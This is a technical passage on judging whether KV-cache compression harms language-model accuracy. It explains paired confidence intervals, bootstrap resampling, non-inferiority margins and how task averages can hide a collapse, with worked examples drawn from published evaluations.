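Ada-KV matched or beat the full cache on every model, but only the Gemma result is evidence that it preserved anything. Gemma could do the task with its full cache and lost two thirds of its score under the simple rule, so the test could detect damage. Mistral scored 59% higher with Ada-KV than with its full cache, but none of its 60 answers had an F1 above 0.5 in either run.

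Two compressed runs can also both score zero. Lee and colleagues found that one compression method scored zero on two of SCBench's retrieval tasks at every budget from 1% to 20%, with or without their correction. They switched to shorter versions of the tasks, on which the compressed model could still answer some questions.

### Two points on 500 examples

Now suppose the reference is strong. A model answers 475 of 500 RULER examples correctly (95%) with its full cache and 465 (93%) after compression.

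If the two runs used different examples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{500}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from −4.9 to +0.9 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated experiments. This one includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance.

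If both runs answered the same examples, the tester can do better. Examples that both runs got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the full-cache run got right, $c$ the number that only the compressed run got right, and $n$ the number of examples. The difference is $(c-b)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

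The same two scores can come from very different values of $b$ and $c$:

| Only the full cache right | Only the compressed run right | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | −3.5 to −0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | −4.1 to +0.1 |
| 33 | 23 | −4.9 to +0.9 |

In the first row the drop is probably real. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. In the last row pairing gives no advantage, because the two runs disagree about as often as two unrelated models with these scores would. That much disagreement is itself concerning, since compression changed 56 answers while lowering the score by 10.

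Pairing also helps explain individual failures. In one of Garcia's LongBench tests, 78 of 162 questions scored below 0.10 after compression, but 83% of those 78 had also scored zero with the full cache, so compression can't have caused those failures.

The formula works only when each answer is scored right or wrong. For tasks with partial credit, a tester can use a paired bootstrap. The tester draws 500 examples at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, keeps both runs' scores for each, and calculates the difference between the runs. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If several questions share a document, the tester should draw whole documents, because a run tends to get those questions right or wrong together.

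### The same drop on 100 examples, and on 8

With 100 examples, scores of 95% and 93% differ by two answers, and the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −8.6 to +4.6 points. A paired test can't show that the drop is real either. Even if the compressed run lost two answers and gained none, chance alone would put both changes in the same direction half the time.

A single cell of Zhang and colleagues' grid is therefore weak evidence, and their conclusions depend on patterns across many cells. The cells aren't independent, because each dataset supplies six of them, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks.

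A gain can also look too large when it is measured on the same questions used to choose which results to report. In the cells of their grid where SnapKV had fallen below the full cache, their own scoring rule beat SnapKV's by an average of 0.54 points. When they used half of the questions to pick the cells and the other half to measure the gain, it shrank to 0.32. If SnapKV happens to do badly on a set of questions, both its gap to the full cache and the new method's gain look larger than they are. Trying several budgets or thresholds and reporting the best creates the same problem, so the chosen setting needs another run on new questions.

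A model can't score 95% or 93% on 8 examples, because each answer is worth 12.5 percentage points. If two models with those true accuracies take the test and their errors are independent, the better one scores higher 32% of the time, they tie 47% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 21% of the time. Even a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of about 31%.

Some otherwise careful evaluations use small tests. Jégou and Jeblick tested Qwen3-32B on 30 competition mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.87, equivalent to one more problem solved, when they removed 60% of its cache.

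For a model that scores about 95%, narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side takes roughly 3,650 examples per run if the runs are unpaired, or about 1,100 if they are paired and disagree as rarely as in the first row of the table.

### How much loss is acceptable

Compression may have done harm even when the interval includes zero. Garcia tested Qwen2.5-3B on 48 LongBench questions with about 11,000 tokens of input. The full cache scored 0.396 and the compressed model 0.336, a loss of 15%. Garcia calls the two scores statistically indistinguishable because the p-value for the difference was 0.088, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With so few questions, the test could easily miss a loss of that size.

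To claim that compression lost nothing important, the tester needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, agreed in advance. The compressed model passes only if every loss in the confidence interval is smaller than the margin. It fails if every loss in the interval is larger, and if the interval contains the margin, the tester needs more examples.

With a margin of 4 points, only the first row of the paired table passes, because its interval goes no lower than −3.5. It is also the only row in which the drop is clearly real, but the drop is small enough to accept under the agreed rule. With a margin of 3 points, no row passes.

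The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the scores and should base it on how the system will be used. Someone who searches case files for evidence may accept a loss of one point, while someone who wants rough summaries may accept five. The margin also has to be much smaller than the difference between the full-cache score and the score without documents. In Garcia's needle test, where the reference score is 0.117, a margin of 0.12 would let an empty cache pass.

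Garcia fixed a margin in advance, 0.02 in F1, to compare eviction rules with one another. On Mistral 7B, four rules that use attention scored 0.011 to 0.021 above the simple rule at two of the budgets. Most of those differences were inside the margin, but the four rules failed the test of equivalence with the simple rule because the interval around the difference also has to fit inside the margin.

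*Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) reports paired comparisons without a margin or confidence intervals, and lists both as missing. Its method stores recent and important parts of the cache in 8 bits and older parts in 3 bits. On the 503 questions of LongBench v2, with inputs cut to 16,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 190 correctly with the full cache and 186 with the compressed one. With compression, five answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right.

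Kozyrev and Maiboroda don't calculate an interval, but those counts give one of about −1.8 to +0.2 points, which is rough because there were only six changes. An unpaired calculation would give −6.8 to +5.2. They stress that every LongBench v2 difference they measured was within one point, but the paired interval extends beyond that, so this result would pass a two-point margin but not a one-point margin. The reference is also weak, because random guessing would get about 126 questions right, and the documents and the model's knowledge together added only about 64.

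### How an average hides a collapse

The hypothetical drop from 95% to 93% becomes more worrying if the 500 examples cover all 13 RULER tasks. Two very different compressed models could produce it:

| | Full cache | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking | 95 | 93 | 69 |
| Each of the other 12 tasks | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| Average of 13 | 95 | 93 | 93 |

Both models could pass a 4-point margin on the average, even though Model A is slightly worse at everything and Model B has lost more than a quarter of its ability to trace variables but is no worse at anything else.

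In a real case from Kozyrev and Maiboroda's results, the average score on eight RULER needle tasks, with 4,000-token inputs and 32 examples per task, fell from 97.3% to 93.8%. They print this drop as 0.9 points, but it is 3.5. Almost all of it came from the task with lookalike codes, where the score fell from 81% to 56%. The score for finding four numbers fell from 97% to 94%, and the other six tasks didn't change.

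If a tester looks for a drop on each of 13 tasks and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$. Garcia uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the 13 p-values to be below $0.05/13$, or about 0.4%. A tester who instead requires every task to pass its non-inferiority margin needs no correction, because a model that is damaged on one task would still have to pass that task by chance. However, an undamaged model may narrowly fail one of the 13 tasks if each has few examples.

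### From scores to claims

The following procedure turns a set of scores into a claim about a compressed model:

1. Write down the claim, the tasks that would support it and the margin for each.
2. Run the full cache and the question alone. If their scores are close, drop the task.
3. Run the compressed model on the same examples and save every answer from every run.
4. Calculate a paired interval for each task. If no answer changed, take $3/n$ as the upper limit on the loss, as with a perfect score.
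5. If the compressed model scored higher, use the controls for distraction and answer format, and count the questions that only the full cache got right.

The interval has to clear the margin on every task in the row that matches the claim:

| Claim | Tasks | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval preserved | Needles with codes, and needles among lookalikes | Evidence at several depths, and strings as long as those the users need |
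| Multi-hop use preserved | Variable tracking with several chains; family facts; MuSiQue | The grader counts wrong names, the model lists every ancestor in order, and it can't answer any hop from memory |
| Branched use preserved | Multi-value and multi-query with 1 to 8 parts | The score is the share of complete answers, and the gap to the full cache doesn't widen as parts are added |

Each claim holds only for the tested model, budget and input length. A result doesn't justify any of the three if the reference is weak, the interval is wider than the margin allows, the only figure is an average over several kinds of task, or the two scores come from different papers. A score near 100% on a plain needle test isn't enough either, since SnapKV passed one at a 5% budget while it lost nearly every longer code.

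By these rules, *Minima-KV* supports part of the first claim. At 16,000 tokens, both runs got all 256 needle examples right, so the overall loss is probably below about 1.2 points. With 32 examples per task, the loss on any single task could be as high as about 9 points. The claim doesn't extend to 4,000 tokens, where a quarter of the lookalike answers disappeared. The other two claims remain untested because none of the tasks isolates a multi-hop chain and the several-needle tasks always ask for four numbers.

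Those scores also come from a slower version of the software than the one whose speed Kozyrev and Maiboroda report. With the faster version's arithmetic, the multi-value score at 16,000 tokens fell from 100% to 78% and the multi-query score fell to 83%, on 16 examples each. A user who wants that speed can't rely on the perfect scores.
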